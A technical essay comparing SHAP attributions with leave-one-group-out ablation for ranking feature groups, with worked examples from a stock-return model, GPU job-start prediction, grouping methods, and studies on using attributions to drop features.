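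Size ranks first in the ablation, so the other six groups compensate less fully for its removal than for that of any other group. Whether size is necessary depends on how much AUC the model loses without it, since some group must rank first even if every loss is tiny. Part of the loss may also come from interactions. If momentum predicts returns differently in small and large companies, removing size also makes momentum less useful.

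Removing turnover, momentum and volatility together would test the proposed substitution, but Han and co-authors did not do this. With one model per test month, it would have added 55 training runs to the 440 above.

The SHAP attributions may also be unreliable, because XGBoost can divide credit between overlapping features quite arbitrarily. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how this might happen. Each split in a tree uses one feature, and a tiny numerical difference decides between two near-copies. Suppose the first tree picks feature A over its near-copy B. That tree removes some of the shared signal from the errors that later trees fit, and what remains slightly favours A. Later trees then pick A more often, which widens the gap in credit between A and B.

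They tested this on simulated data with a group of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, the top feature's share of the group's SHAP total kept growing. When they instead averaged separately trained models with the same total number of trees, the share stayed flat. On a breast cancer data set, their score for how consistently repeated runs ranked the features was 0.376 for the single best model and 0.925 after averaging over a varied set of models.

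Summing SHAP values within a group removes much of this arbitrariness when the near-copies are in the same group. It does not help if the model can use turnover in place of volatility, because they are in different groups. Retraining over 55 test months probably averages out some of the effect, but less than training independent models would, since successive training windows share most of their data.

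### Influence on the output without a gain in accuracy

Valuation ratios receive 10.7 per cent of the attribution, yet removing them raises the mean AUC by 0.0009. They could be redundant, but this result could also occur without redundancy, because SHAP measures how far a group moves the model's output, whether or not that brings it closer to the truth.

A single independent input is enough to show this. Suppose its true coefficient is $\beta$, the fitted model gives it a coefficient of $b$, and its variance is 1. With the input, the model has an error of $(\beta - b)^2$ from this source. Without it, the error is $\beta^2$. Removing the input therefore changes squared error by

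$$\beta^2 - (\beta - b)^2 = b(2\beta - b).$$

For positive coefficients, this is negative whenever $b$ is more than twice $\beta$, so removing the input improves the model. If $\beta = 0.1$ and $b = 0.25$, removing the input lowers squared error by 0.0125, although its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.20. With the correct coefficient, that value would be 0.08. Overfitting thus raises the attribution and lowers accuracy, even if no other input carries the same information.

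Tree models can give weight to inputs unrelated to the target. *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection* (2021) simulated data with six features, three of them unrelated to the target. XGBoost's own importance scores gave these three some weight, and SHAP gave them more. When the noise in the target doubled, both methods scored the three irrelevant features about as highly as two of the three relevant ones. Share returns are very noisy, so some of the attribution in the A-share model probably goes to irrelevant inputs.

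A meaningless input can receive a non-zero SHAP score even when the values are calculated on new cases. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) examined a model of survival on the *Titanic* whose inputs included a meaningless passenger number. The number received a clearly non-zero SHAP score on passengers that the trees had not seen in training. The score disappeared when the paper multiplied each of these passengers' SHAP values by the actual outcome before averaging. Fitted noise raises predictions about as often for people who died as for people who survived, so the values cancel after this multiplication.

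An input can also start out useful and become harmful. Lundberg and colleagues found such a case by calculating SHAP values for a model's loss instead of its output. They trained a model on one year of hospital records to predict how long procedures would take, then followed it over the next three years. A feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, reduced the loss at first. Its benefit shrank as technology and staffing changed, and eventually it increased the loss. The fixed model was still using the feature, so ordinary SHAP values would still have attributed part of the model's output to it.

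In *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance*, Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues (2025) trained XGBoost on 207 characteristics of US companies, sorted into 20 groups, and used its forecasts to choose a portfolio for each month from 1973 to 2021. They calculated Shapley values with the portfolio's performance as the payoff, without refitting the models. The groups for sales and for ownership had negative values on every performance measure they used, so the models' reliance on these groups made the portfolio perform worse.

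They also tried frozen-model ablation, which often gave estimates of the groups' contributions that differed substantially from the Shapley values. Both methods keep the model fixed and measure performance, so with data of this kind, the choice of subsets alone can change the estimates a lot.

Redundancy is a serious alternative to fitted noise as an explanation for the valuation ratios' results in the A-share model. The price-to-earnings ratio is a company's market value divided by its earnings, so if the size and fundamentals groups contain similar quantities, trees could reconstruct part of the ratio from them. A model retrained without the valuation group would then lose little, even if the original model had made good use of that group.

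Dividing a model's AUC among its features could help to separate the two explanations. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (Hué, Hurlin and colleagues, 2022) calculates Shapley values with a performance measure as the payoff, without refitting the model. For AUC, the values add up to the model's AUC minus 0.5, the AUC it would have if the target were unrelated to every feature. In the paper's model of car loan defaults, the features that contributed most to AUC were not necessarily those with the highest SHAP values.

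The method would divide the A-share model's 0.047 above chance among the seven groups. If the share for valuation ratios were close to zero, fitted noise would be the more likely explanation. If it were clearly positive, the model must have gained accuracy from them, and their near-zero ablation loss would suggest that other groups compensate when they are removed. Training a model on valuation ratios alone would also help, because an AUC well above 0.5 would show that they contain information about returns.

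AUC can also miss some of what SHAP measures, because it depends only on the order of the scores. For example, a market-wide rise in share prices in one month could make the valuation ratios lower every share's score by the same amount. Each share would then have a non-zero SHAP value for valuation, but the order of the shares within that month, and therefore the month's AUC, would not change.

The gain of 0.0009 may be due to chance. Suppose each month had 3,600 shares, half of them positive cases, and all outcomes were independent. By our calculation, the standard error of the mean AUC over 55 months would be about 0.0013. Shares tend to move together, which makes the real uncertainty larger, although comparing two models on the same months cancels some of it. It is safer to conclude that the model does about equally well without valuation ratios, which is still striking given that they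 receive a tenth of the attribution.

### How fragile the correlation is

The ρ of 0.54 comes from adding the absolute SHAP values within each group. If we average them instead, ρ rises to 0.64. With 13 features in seven groups, the typical group has only one or two, so one more feature can greatly change a group's sum. Choosing between the sum and the average doesn't change the model or the ablation results.

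The rank correlation also depends on near-ties. Turnover and size have almost the same summed attribution. If they swapped ranks, the squared rank differences would add up to 22 instead of 26, and ρ would be 0.61. Kendall's τ would rise from 0.24 to 0.33, because one more pair would agree.

Ablation also exactly reverses the SHAP order of the last three groups, which contributes 8 of the 26 points. If these groups had kept their SHAP order, ρ would be 0.68. Momentum's fall is the largest single disagreement in the table and contributes 9 points.

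A small change in the training data might reverse a near-tie. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, keep every split in a tree fixed and calculate how far its SHAP values could move if a few cases with unknown outcomes were added. A leaf with 20 positive cases out of 50 predicts 0.40. With two more cases, the prediction could be between 20/52 and 22/52, or about 0.38 and 0.42. When the splits are fixed, each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf predictions, so a range for the leaves gives a range for the SHAP value.

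Zhu and colleagues found that the values for some individual cases were very fragile even under these limited changes. Averages over thousands of shares should be steadier. But new training data would usually also change the splits, and either change could affect the order of turnover and size.

The choice of period could matter more than any of this. In US data, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that momentum usually improved the portfolio's performance up to 2002 and often reduced it afterwards. The A-share ranking is based on only 55 test months, compared with 588 in the US study.

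## Five groups of unequal size: predicting which GPU jobs start

The A-share model predicted little better than guessing, so chance could account for much of the disagreement between its two rankings. Jobs on a computing cluster are more predictable. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, analysed a public log of jobs on Alibaba machines with GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. In 52.7 per cent of about 40 million labelled records, the job took up GPUs but never became ready to compute. A scheduler that could predict this would admit other jobs first.

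Their model predicts readiness from nine attributes in five groups. The job-profile group has four attributes: the type of job (such as training), the type of AI model, whether the request is for generative AI, and its priority. Duration, GPU model and request size (the number of GPUs) each form their own group. The scheduling and concurrency group contains the scheduling delay and the number of concurrent requests on the same machine.

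LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting similar to XGBoost, reached an AUC of 0.8187. Zhang and Liao split the data into five folds by machine, so no machine appeared in both the training and test data. Otherwise the model could have memorised which machines usually fail to start jobs. Attributes that help identify a machine, such as its number of concurrent requests, might then have looked more important than they would be on a new machine.

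The SHAP values come from the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP. When a tree splits on an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. This only approximates the conditional value function, and Jullum and colleagues warn that the results may be highly inaccurate. Zhang and Liao summed the features' mean absolute SHAP values within each group, using 20,000 held-out records. For the ablation, they removed one group at a time, retrained the model, and compared its AUC with that of the full model, which scored 0.8167 in a separate fit.

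| Group | Features | Summed absolute SHAP | AUC change after removal | AUC of the group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job profile | 4 | 0.9874 | −0.0328 | 0.6152 |
| Duration | 1 | 0.6606 | −0.0669 | 0.6567 |
| GPU model | 1 | 0.4710 | −0.0409 | 0.6222 |
| Scheduling and concurrency | 2 | 0.2857 | −0.0133 | – |
| Request size | 1 | 0.1748 | −0.0098 | – |

The squared rank differences add up to 6, so by our calculation ρ = 1 − (6 × 6)/(5 × 24) = 0.7. All of the disagreement comes from job profile, which ranks first by SHAP and third by ablation. The other four groups stay in the same order relative to each other.

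If we divide each group's attribution by its number of features, job profile drops to third place, at 0.25, and ρ rises to 0.9. The two rankings then disagree only about the last two places, because scheduling and concurrency (0.14) now falls below request size (0.17).

Zhang and Liao give two reasons for the disagreement. Summed attributions grow with the number of features in a group, and ablation losses depend on whether other groups can substitute for the missing one. They base their conclusions on the two points where the rankings agree, that three groups dominate and that request size comes last. But SHAP puts request size last only if one sums the values within each group. Averaging them puts scheduling and concurrency last.

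### Group size or redundancy

Either inflation by group size or redundancy would make job profile rank lower by ablation than by SHAP, but we would expect different results from a model trained on job profile alone. If job profile were the most informative group, and its ablation loss were small only because other groups carry the same information, it should do best by itself. But its AUC is the lowest of the three that Zhang and Liao report for single groups.

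Achieving these figures requires a trained model, because sorting jobs by the raw value of any single attribute gives an AUC of at most 0.579. For duration, a trained model reaches 0.657. Jobs with very short and very long declared durations both became ready more often than average (56 and 64 per cent, against 47), and sorting by duration cannot rank both groups above the jobs in between.

Duration, GPU model and job profile rank in the same order whether they are added first or last. Alone, they raise the AUC above the 0.5 of random guessing by 0.157, 0.122 and 0.115, respectively. Added last, they raise it by 0.067, 0.041 and 0.033. The difference between the two gains, our rough measure of redundancy, is 0.090, 0.081 and 0.082. Job profile's difference is similar to the other two, so redundancy between groups is a weak explanation for why it in particular falls in the ablation ranking.

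Zhang and Liao's lookup tables also suggest that job profile does not overlap heavily with duration or GPU model. The tables predict readiness from how often past jobs with the same attribute values became ready. A table of job type and duration reached an AUC of 0.693, and a table of GPU model and job type reached 0.679. Suppose that two groups provide independent, normally distributed signals with equal variance, both among jobs that became ready and among those that did not. We calculate that job profile and duration would then reach 0.69 together, while job profile and GPU model would reach 0.67. The tables did at least as well, even though job type is only one of the four job-profile attributes. Heavy overlap would normally have kept the tables below these figures.

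However, inflation by group size also has a problem as an explanation. The absolute sum exceeds the signed sum only when features in the same group push a prediction in opposite directions. Job profile's 0.9874 would have to shrink by a third through such cancellation to fall below duration, and by just over half to fall below GPU model as well.

How much cancels depends on how the features relate to each other and to the outcome. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models*, measure a group by the mean absolute value of its summed contributions and call the absolute sum flawed, because it inflates larger groups. They trained additive models, which give each feature its own function, on simulated data with two features, $x$ and $z$:

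- When $z$ was a copy of $x$, each feature carried half of the signal. The pair was about twice as important as either feature, so nothing cancelled.
- When the outcome depended on whether $x$ exceeded $z$, and the two were independent, the pair was only slightly more important than one feature.
- When the outcome was the same but $z$ closely followed $x$, the pair was less important than either feature, because most of their contributions cancelled.

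Three of the job-profile attributes seem to carry much the same information. Offline inference accounts for 79.7 per cent of records, generative models for 79.4 per cent, and requests flagged as generative for 77.8 per cent. Jobs in each of these categories became ready 42 or 43 per cent of the time. The three categories seem likely to contain the same jobs, though similar percentages do not prove it. If LightGBM splits one signal among the three attributes, their SHAP values will mostly have the same sign, and the absolute sum will hardly exceed the signed sum.

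Interactions between groups complicate both explanations. Logistic regression, which adds up a separate effect for each input, reached an AUC of 0.703 on the same folds. Much of LightGBM's advantage must come from interactions or curved effects. As with company size in the A-share model, duration may rank first in the ablation partly because removing it makes other attributes less useful. Interactions could also have raised the AUCs of the lookup tables and so hidden some redundancy.

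The combined information also helped scheduling in simulated replays, where Zhang and Liao admitted jobs in order of predicted readiness. With the lookup table for job type and duration, the share of GPUs held by jobs that never became ready fell from 43.6 to 33.9 per cent. With all nine attributes, it fell to 27.2 per cent.

The ablation order is also somewhat uncertain. The losses for GPU model and job profile differ by 0.0081, while the 95 per cent interval for the full model's AUC is 0.0114 wide. Comparing both reduced models on the same records would remove some of that uncertainty, but perhaps not all. If the two groups swapped places, ρ would be 0.9 with summed attributions and 0.8 with averages, so summing would agree better with ablation than averaging.

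So the alone scores favour inflation, the near-copies inside the group count against it, and neither is decisive. Adding up job profile's signed SHAP values for each record before taking the absolute value would test for cancellation without any training. If the result stays near 0.99, cancellation is not the cause. A joint removal test would require retraining without job profile and each of the other four groups in turn, which would take 20 training runs with five folds.

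### Adding up features or treating groups as players

Signed sums can also favour larger groups when copies of a signal are spread over several groups. Suppose three features are exact copies, two of them in one group and the third in another. Under the conditional value function, each copy gets a third of the credit, so the sums give the larger group two thirds. If we treat the groups as players, each group gets half, because either one alone supplies the whole signal. With nine copies against one, the sums would give the larger group 90 per cent, although the extra copies add no information. Each group's ablation loss would be zero in both examples.

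Treating groups as players does not always prevent this. If a linear model spreads its weight evenly over the three copies, interventional SHAP gives the larger group two thirds of the credit under either rule, because the model takes two thirds of the signal from that group.

Jullum and colleagues used simulations to measure how far the two rules diverge under the conditional value function. They drew ten normally distributed features with the same correlation between every pair: 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. They divided the features either into groups of four, four and two, or into five pairs. One family of models was linear, and the other summed the features' cosines. Each family had a version without interactions, one with interactions within groups, and one with interactions between groups. After scaling every model's output to a standard deviation of 1, they calculated the average absolute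 gap between the two rules on 100 test cases.

For the linear family, the gap widened with correlation, but interactions between groups made little difference. The gap also tended to be larger and more variable with three groups than with five pairs. Jullum and colleagues suggest that larger groups add more variance to the summed values.

In the cosine model with interactions between groups, by contrast, the reported gap was large even when all features were independent, and more correlation did not widen it. This is surprising because each interaction in that model involves only two features. When features are independent, both rules split such an effect equally between the two groups, so by our calculation the true gap is zero. The reported gap may come from sampling error, since each expected output was estimated from 1,000 random draws.

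Another experiment fixed the correlation inside groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups. When the correlation between groups was low, the gap stayed small. With five pairs, the gap grew only when that correlation was strong. The choice of rule therefore matters most when features in different groups are dependent, which is also when redundancy is likely to make SHAP and ablation disagree. A comparison that adds up the features' SHAP values could then mix an effect of the aggregation rule with an effect of redundancy. However, the experiments measured gaps in attribution, which may not change the order of the groups.

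### Stability under different partitions

Jullum and colleagues describe two ways to choose the groups. The first is to group features by meaning, as Zhang and Liao did. For house prices, the groups might be the building, its location and its sales history. The second is to use a clustering algorithm to group features that depend on each other. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard and suggest explaining the same predictions with several groupings.

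The grouping affects how much a SHAP ranking changes between models trained on the same data. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives an example much like our $A$, $B$ and $C$. Features $X_1$ and $X_2$ each equal a common signal plus a little noise, and $X_3$ is independent of both. As before, models that divide the weight differently between $X_1$ and $X_2$ predict almost equally well but have very different interventional SHAP values.

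We can extend this to groups. The table gives mean absolute attributions for two partitions, calculated from signed sums, where $X_3$ has a variance of 1 and the noise in $X_1$ and $X_2$ is close to zero.

| Fitted model | Partition 1: {X₁, X₂} and {X₃} | Partition 2: {X₁, X₃} and {X₂} |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1 + x_3$ | 1.60 and 0.80 | 1.78 and 0 |
| $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ | 1.60 and 0.80 | 1.13 and 0.80 |
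| $2x_2 + x_3$ | 1.60 and 0.80 | 0.80 and 1.60 |

All three models give the same result when the near-copies are in one group, but when the near-copies are split across groups, the ranking reverses between models that predict almost equally well. A SHAP ranking from a single trained model would not show this reversal.

Conditional SHAP is stable under either partition. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the mean squared difference between two models' conditional Shapley explanations, summed over the features, cannot exceed the mean squared difference between their predictions. Interventional values have no such limit in general, because two models can agree on every real case and still differ on feature combinations that never occur in the data. The authors, who work for a lender, point out that this could cause trouble when a firm periodically retrains its models. Rejected applicants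 could receive different reasons from models that make nearly the same decisions.

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if features in different groups are independent, interventional and conditional values are equal when the groups are the players. The interventional values therefore become stable too. When single-feature values are summed within each group instead, the proof also requires the model to be a sum of separate functions, one per group.

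They also consider values such as the Owen value, which first divides the payoff among groups and then divides each group's share among its features. If the groups are independent, adding up the feature values in each group gives the same result as treating the groups as players, under both value functions. The results are still approximately equal if the groups are weakly dependent, which is useful because real groups are rarely independent.

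To find such groups, Miroshnikov and colleagues cluster features by the maximal information coefficient, a measure of dependence that can detect curved as well as straight-line relationships. But the resulting clusters may not be the groups someone needs to compare. If clustering merged parts of the spam filter's embedding with the hand-made features, the ranking would be more stable but would no longer help the engineer decide whether to keep the embedding.

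### Predicting a group from the features outside it

When the purpose of a comparison fixes the groups, one can still measure how much they depend on each other before calculating any ranking. Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, offer a way to do this. LUCID itself is an importance score for a fixed model. It replaces a feature or group with plausible values given all the other features, and measures how much the prediction changes. To help interpret the scores for groups, they define the outside predictability of a group $G$ with $d$ features as

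$$R_G^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j \in G}\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(X_j \mid X_{-G})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(X_j)}.$$

The fraction is the share of a feature's variance left after predicting the feature as well as possible from everything outside the group. The formula averages this share over the group's features and subtracts the average from 1. A value near 1 means the other groups can nearly reconstruct this one, and a value near 0 means they predict little of it. For categorical features, such as season, Wang and colleagues replace variance with Gini impurity, the probability that two random draws fall into different categories.

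A companion measure, within-group predictability, is based on the variance in each feature that features outside the group leave unexplained. It is the average proportion of that variance that the other features in the group can explain.

They calculated both measures for 8,645 hourly records of bicycle hire in 2011. The model had five features: hour, working day, temperature, humidity and season.

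| Group | Outside predictability | Within-group predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and humidity | 0.482 | 0.190 |
| Humidity and season | 0.298 | 0.054 |
| Season and temperature | 0.198 | 0.450 |
| Season, humidity and temperature | 0.095 | 0.410 |

The features outside the temperature and humidity group predict almost half of its variance because they include season. Moving season into the group cuts the figure to 0.095. A model retrained without temperature and humidity could therefore still use season as a good substitute, but removing all three would leave very little to replace them. The high within-group figure for the three weather features also fits the LUCID scores, since replacing all three at once during the day changed the predictions much more than the sum of their separate scores would suggest.

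In the three-group example solved by hand, $B$ predicts $A$ with an $R_G^2$ of $0.95^2 = 0.9025$, and $A$'s ablation loss is the remaining 0.0975. The high $R_G^2$ would have been a reason to suspect that $A$ and $B$ would rank much lower by ablation than by SHAP. $R_G^2$ is 0 for $C$, and also for $A$ and $B$ if they are merged into one group.

Outside predictability would have given the same warning when the correlation was −0.95, although neither group could then replace the other. It is calculated from the inputs alone and does not use the target. A group of ten features could score 0.9 because features outside the group predict nine of them perfectly, while the tenth contains everything useful about the target. Removing that group would make predictions much worse despite the high score. The opposite can happen with the spam filter's embedding. Its 300 coordinates might be hard to predict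 from ten hand-made features, even if those ten capture most of the embedding's information about spam.

Wang and colleagues note that a value of 0 does not prove independence, because the outside features might predict how widely a feature varies without predicting its average. They describe their measures as diagnostics, not as a rule for forming groups. Pairwise correlations are a weaker check. A single feature's squared correlation with any one other feature cannot exceed its outside predictability, and it can be far lower when several features predict it together.

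Wang and colleagues estimated these quantities with a model of each feature's full conditional distribution. In a separate test with about 102,000 records and ten features, fitting that model and computing the LUCID scores took about two and a half hours per feature. Outside predictability requires much less computation, because an ordinary regression or classifier can estimate how well one set of inputs predicts another.

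In the GPU study, redundancy could be checked by predicting each of the four job-profile attributes from the five attributes outside that group. If the predictions were poor, redundancy would be an unlikely reason for the group's fall from first to third, and the remaining explanations would be inflation by group size, interactions and fitted noise. If the predictions were good, a joint removal test would still be needed to show whether the shared information is also what predicts readiness.

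## Using attributions to decide which inputs to remove

Leave-one-group-out ablation requires retraining the model once for each group, which is slow when a model has hundreds of features. SHAP values can be computed from a single trained model, so many teams use them to choose which inputs to drop. This works if removing inputs with low SHAP scores hurts the model's performance less than removing inputs with high scores.

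A high SHAP score is some evidence that removing an input will hurt performance. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) applies TreeSHAP to models that predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Removing the highest-ranked features and retraining lowered the AUC more than removing the same number at random, on both data sets and however many features were dropped. But random removal is a weak baseline. Other reasonable rankings lowered the AUC about as much, and they often chose the same features.

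In *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), removing one of the ten features with the highest SHAP scores often made the model worse. The paper's selection rule drops the lower-ranked feature of a highly correlated pair, unless that feature is in the top ten. In the three-group example, this rule would keep both $A$ and $B$, although a retrained model needs only one of them.

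### Predicting accuracy from SHAP values

*REFRESH* (Sharma, Lecue and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea more directly by using SHAP values to predict how accurate a model would be without certain inputs, then training the reduced models to check. The aim was to help lenders revise an existing model, for example to make it fairer, without training a new one for every possible set of inputs.

To predict the output without a group $G$, they subtract the group's SHAP values from the original output:

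$$\hat f_{-G}(x) = f(x) - \sum_{j \in G}\phi_j(x).$$

If the model gives an applicant a default risk of 0.30 and SHAP attributes 0.08 of this to the group, the predicted risk without the group is 0.22. Repeating this subtraction for every applicant gives a new ranking of applicants by risk, and therefore a predicted AUC.

Their main data set has 307,511 loan records and 466 features from Home Credit, which lends to people with poor credit histories. They also used two smaller sets, COMPAS (reoffending) and HMDA (US mortgage applications). To form groups, they built a network of correlated features (threshold 0.7) and divided it with the Louvain method, a clustering algorithm for networks.

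Sharma and colleagues compared the predicted AUCs with those of retrained models. The two were fairly close when they removed a whole group, but the predicted AUC was always too low when they removed one randomly chosen feature from a group. They explain that the retrained model relies more on the other features in the group, which the subtraction does not account for.

The three-group example shows the same pattern. Subtracting $A$'s SHAP values leaves $B + 0.5C$, which raises squared error by 1, about ten times the increase after retraining without $A$. Subtracting the values of both $A$ and $B$ leaves $0.5C$, which is what a model retrained without them would learn, so the predicted and actual increases are both 3.9.

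Sharma and colleagues found that a correlation threshold of 0.7 worked best across their data sets, and that the largest error was much higher at very low thresholds than at very high ones. A low threshold probably puts loosely related features into large groups, so each prediction requires subtracting many SHAP values at once. A very high threshold can separate features that could still replace each other.

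Sharma and colleagues show the errors of their whole-group predictions only in plots and give no average, so it is hard to tell how good the predictions are. They also did not compare their method with a rule that always predicts "no change", which would do well if removing one group out of many barely changes the AUC, as may be the case. They used the predictions to decide which features to add or remove, but still trained 121 models to measure the actual AUC and fairness.

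### When a small score makes removal safe

A low SHAP score does not guarantee that a feature is safe to remove. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a feature can have an interventional SHAP value of zero in every real case even though the model's output depends on it.

Their example is a function of two features whose real values lie on a ring. We can show the same thing with four equally likely cases, where $(x_1, x_2)$ is (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the model is

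$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - 4x_2^2).$$

One of the two features is always zero, so the output equals $x_1$ in every real case. Now take the case (1, 0) and calculate the SHAP value of $x_1$:

1. If $x_1$ joins first, $x_2$ is drawn at random. Half the time it is 0 and the output is 1. Otherwise it is 1 or −1 and the output is −3. The average is −1, compared with 0 when no features are known, so $x_1$ contributes −1.
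2. If $x_1$ joins second, the output is 1, compared with an average of 0 when only $x_2 = 0$ is known. So $x_1$ contributes 1.

The SHAP value is the average of −1 and 1, which is zero, and it is also zero in the other three cases. A team that dropped $x_1$ because its SHAP values are zero would lose all predictive power, since $x_2$ alone cannot predict the output.

The cancellation comes from combinations such as (1, 1), which interventional SHAP evaluates even though they never occur in the data. This function is contrived, and a trained model is unlikely to produce such an exact cancellation, but its output on combinations like these can be unreliable.

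Bhattacharjee and colleagues fix the rule by calculating SHAP values on those combinations too. They shuffle every column of the data independently, then average the SHAP values on the shuffled rows. In our example, a quarter of the shuffled rows have both features non-zero. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is 2 or −2 in these rows and zero in the rest, so its mean absolute score rises from 0 to 0.5.

They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero at every combination that shuffling could produce, the model does not depend on the feature at any of them. They also prove a version for small scores. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1, there are $d$ features, and feature $i$ has a mean absolute SHAP value of at most $\epsilon$ on shuffled data. Then some function $g$ that does not use feature $i$ satisfies

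$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X^*) - g(X^*))^2\bigr] < d^2\epsilon,$$

where $X^*$ is a shuffled row. A similar result holds for KernelSHAP, a popular way to approximate SHAP values by regression, even if its approximation is poor.

This bound is very loose for models with many features. A function that always returns 0.5 is never more than 0.25 from $f$ in squared error, so the bound is informative only if $d^2\epsilon$ is below 0.25. For the spam filter's 310 features, we calculate that $\epsilon$ would have to be below 0.0000026. The proof also gives a bound based on the mean squared SHAP value. Its condition is easier to meet, since the square root of that mean must be below about 0.0016.

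Treating each group as a single player would help. The proof does not seem to require that each player be a single number, so it should also work for groups if each group's columns are shuffled together. With two players, the embedding and the hand-made features, the threshold for $\epsilon$ would be about 0.06.

The theorem applies to the fitted model, without retraining, and compares $g$ with the model's output, not with the true outcome. If the repaired score is exactly zero, $f$ already works without the feature, so a good learning algorithm should be able to do as well without it. If the score is small, $g$ is close to $f$ on average over shuffled rows. But when features are strongly correlated, real cases may be a small fraction of those rows, and $g$ could be much less accurate on the real cases.

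The theorem also does not imply that removing a high-scoring input reduces the model's performance, and $A$ and $B$ are counterexamples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wanted to make the existing practice of eliminating features with SHAP safer, but they do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for this.

The bound is also limited to one feature at a time. Suppose a model averages 100 exact copies of a signal with variance 1, and the outcome is that signal plus noise. Each copy has a mean absolute SHAP value of only 0.008. Removing one copy and retraining doesn't change the squared error, but removing all 100 raises it by 1. Shuffling hides this problem because it makes the copies independent, which reduces the variance of their average to 0.01.

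For the original data, summing the copies' signed SHAP values before taking the absolute value gives 0.80, which shows their joint importance. A team that plans to drop many low-scoring features could run the same check on all of them together, though interactions can make it less reliable.

### Two inputs that each seem unnecessary

*MODELLENS* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example of redundant inputs. It trains a ranking model on 1.62 million published test results to predict which AI models will perform best on a given data set. The inputs include each AI model's name and a text description. The name often reveals the model's family and size, and the description often repeats this information.

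Cai and colleagues scored each of these inputs in two ways, by leaving it out and by averaging its contribution over subsets of the others, as a Shapley value does. The name and the description each improved the rankings considerably on its own, but added much less when the other was present. Both therefore looked less important under leave-one-out scoring than under Shapley-style scoring.

Both scores measure performance, so this gap cannot come from the difference between changing a model's output and making it more accurate. The paper does not say whether the authors retrained the model for each subset. If they used the same procedure for both scores, retraining cannot explain the gap either, and the remaining explanation is the choice of subsets.

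Someone who wants a simpler system could probably drop either the name or the description, but should not drop both. The choice depends on future inputs as well as these scores. If new models have uninformative names, the name will be a worse substitute for the description than it was in the test data.

How well other inputs compensate can also depend on the performance measure. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues withheld every result for 13 families of language models, so the system learned nothing about those families' identities. A quality score for its top ten recommendations fell only from 0.76 to 0.72, but a weighted Kendall's τ for the whole ranking fell from 0.16 to −0.08. Size and description seem to have been enough to find good candidates, but not to rank them all. The system also lost the training examples for those families, so this was not a pure ablation.

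### Why cheap removals do not add up

With many groups, the difference between separate and joint effects can be large. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest removes features from its recommendation models. The team starts with frozen-model ablation, shuffling one feature group at a time and recording the percentage change in performance. They don't use SHAP, because it would take too much computation for thousands of features.

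For one model, 189 groups passed an initial test because shuffling any one of them did not lower the AUC for predicting closeups, which are users' taps to enlarge an image. For many groups, shuffling raised the AUC slightly. Arun and colleagues then shuffled all 189 groups together and compared the resulting change in AUC with the sum of the separate changes. They repeated this for clickthroughs and for PR-AUC, a performance measure that focuses on the positive cases.

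| Prediction and measure | Sum of separate changes | Change when shuffled together |
|---|---|---|
| Closeup, AUC | +6.55% | +3.08% |
| Closeup, PR-AUC | +4.91% | +2.35% |
| Clickthrough, AUC | −10.70% | +2.00% |
| Clickthrough, PR-AUC | – | −3.77% |

The separate changes overstate the gain for closeups by about a factor of two and have the wrong sign for clickthrough AUC. The last row shows that the model still relied on the groups for one of its predictions, so testing only closeups would have missed a loss.

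Each separate change measures the effect of shuffling one group while the others are intact, so the changes may not add up when several groups are shuffled. Suppose a model adds the same useless signal, with variance 1, from two groups with a weight of 0.5 each. The signal adds 1 to squared error. Removing either copy cuts this to 0.25, a gain of 0.75, but removing both gains only 1, less than the 1.5 obtained by adding the separate gains. With useful signals, removing both groups can cause a large loss even when removing either alone causes a small one, as the joint removal test showed for $A$ and $B$.

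Arun and colleagues also shuffled the groups cumulatively, starting with those that seemed least important. The closeup AUC was up 3.90 per cent after the first 64 groups, but only 3.08 per cent by the end. Of the 176 steps that changed the AUC, 68 lowered it, although every group had passed the test on its own.

Selection could explain part of the gap between the separate and joint changes, because groups that scored well by chance were more likely to pass, which inflates the sum of the separate changes. To see how much a group's position matters, Arun and colleagues repeated the process in 20 random orders. The average step was 0.033 per cent among the first 38 positions and 0.003 per cent among the last 38. By our calculation, the average separate change was 0.035 per cent, close to the figure for early positions. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from what had already been shuffled,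 and little of it from selection.

The total was much more certain than the contributions of individual groups. In each order, the steps must add up to the effect of shuffling everything, and the average total had a standard error of 0.008 percentage points. Of the 176 groups with a positive separate score, only 53 raised the AUC in all 20 orders. One embedding entered the model in two places, and its copies received average scores of +0.080 and −0.050 per cent. Both copies carry the same information, so only their combined effect has a clear meaning.

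### Choosing what to remove first

The order of removal can also determine which inputs remain. Suppose the spam filter's embedding captures both the wording of a message and its number of links, while one hand-made group captures only the wording and another only the links. Removing any one of the three and retraining does not hurt the filter's performance.

If the engineer removes the embedding first, both hand-made groups become necessary, though they take little compute. If the engineer removes the wording group first, they can also remove the links group, but the embedding that remains is necessary and takes much more compute.

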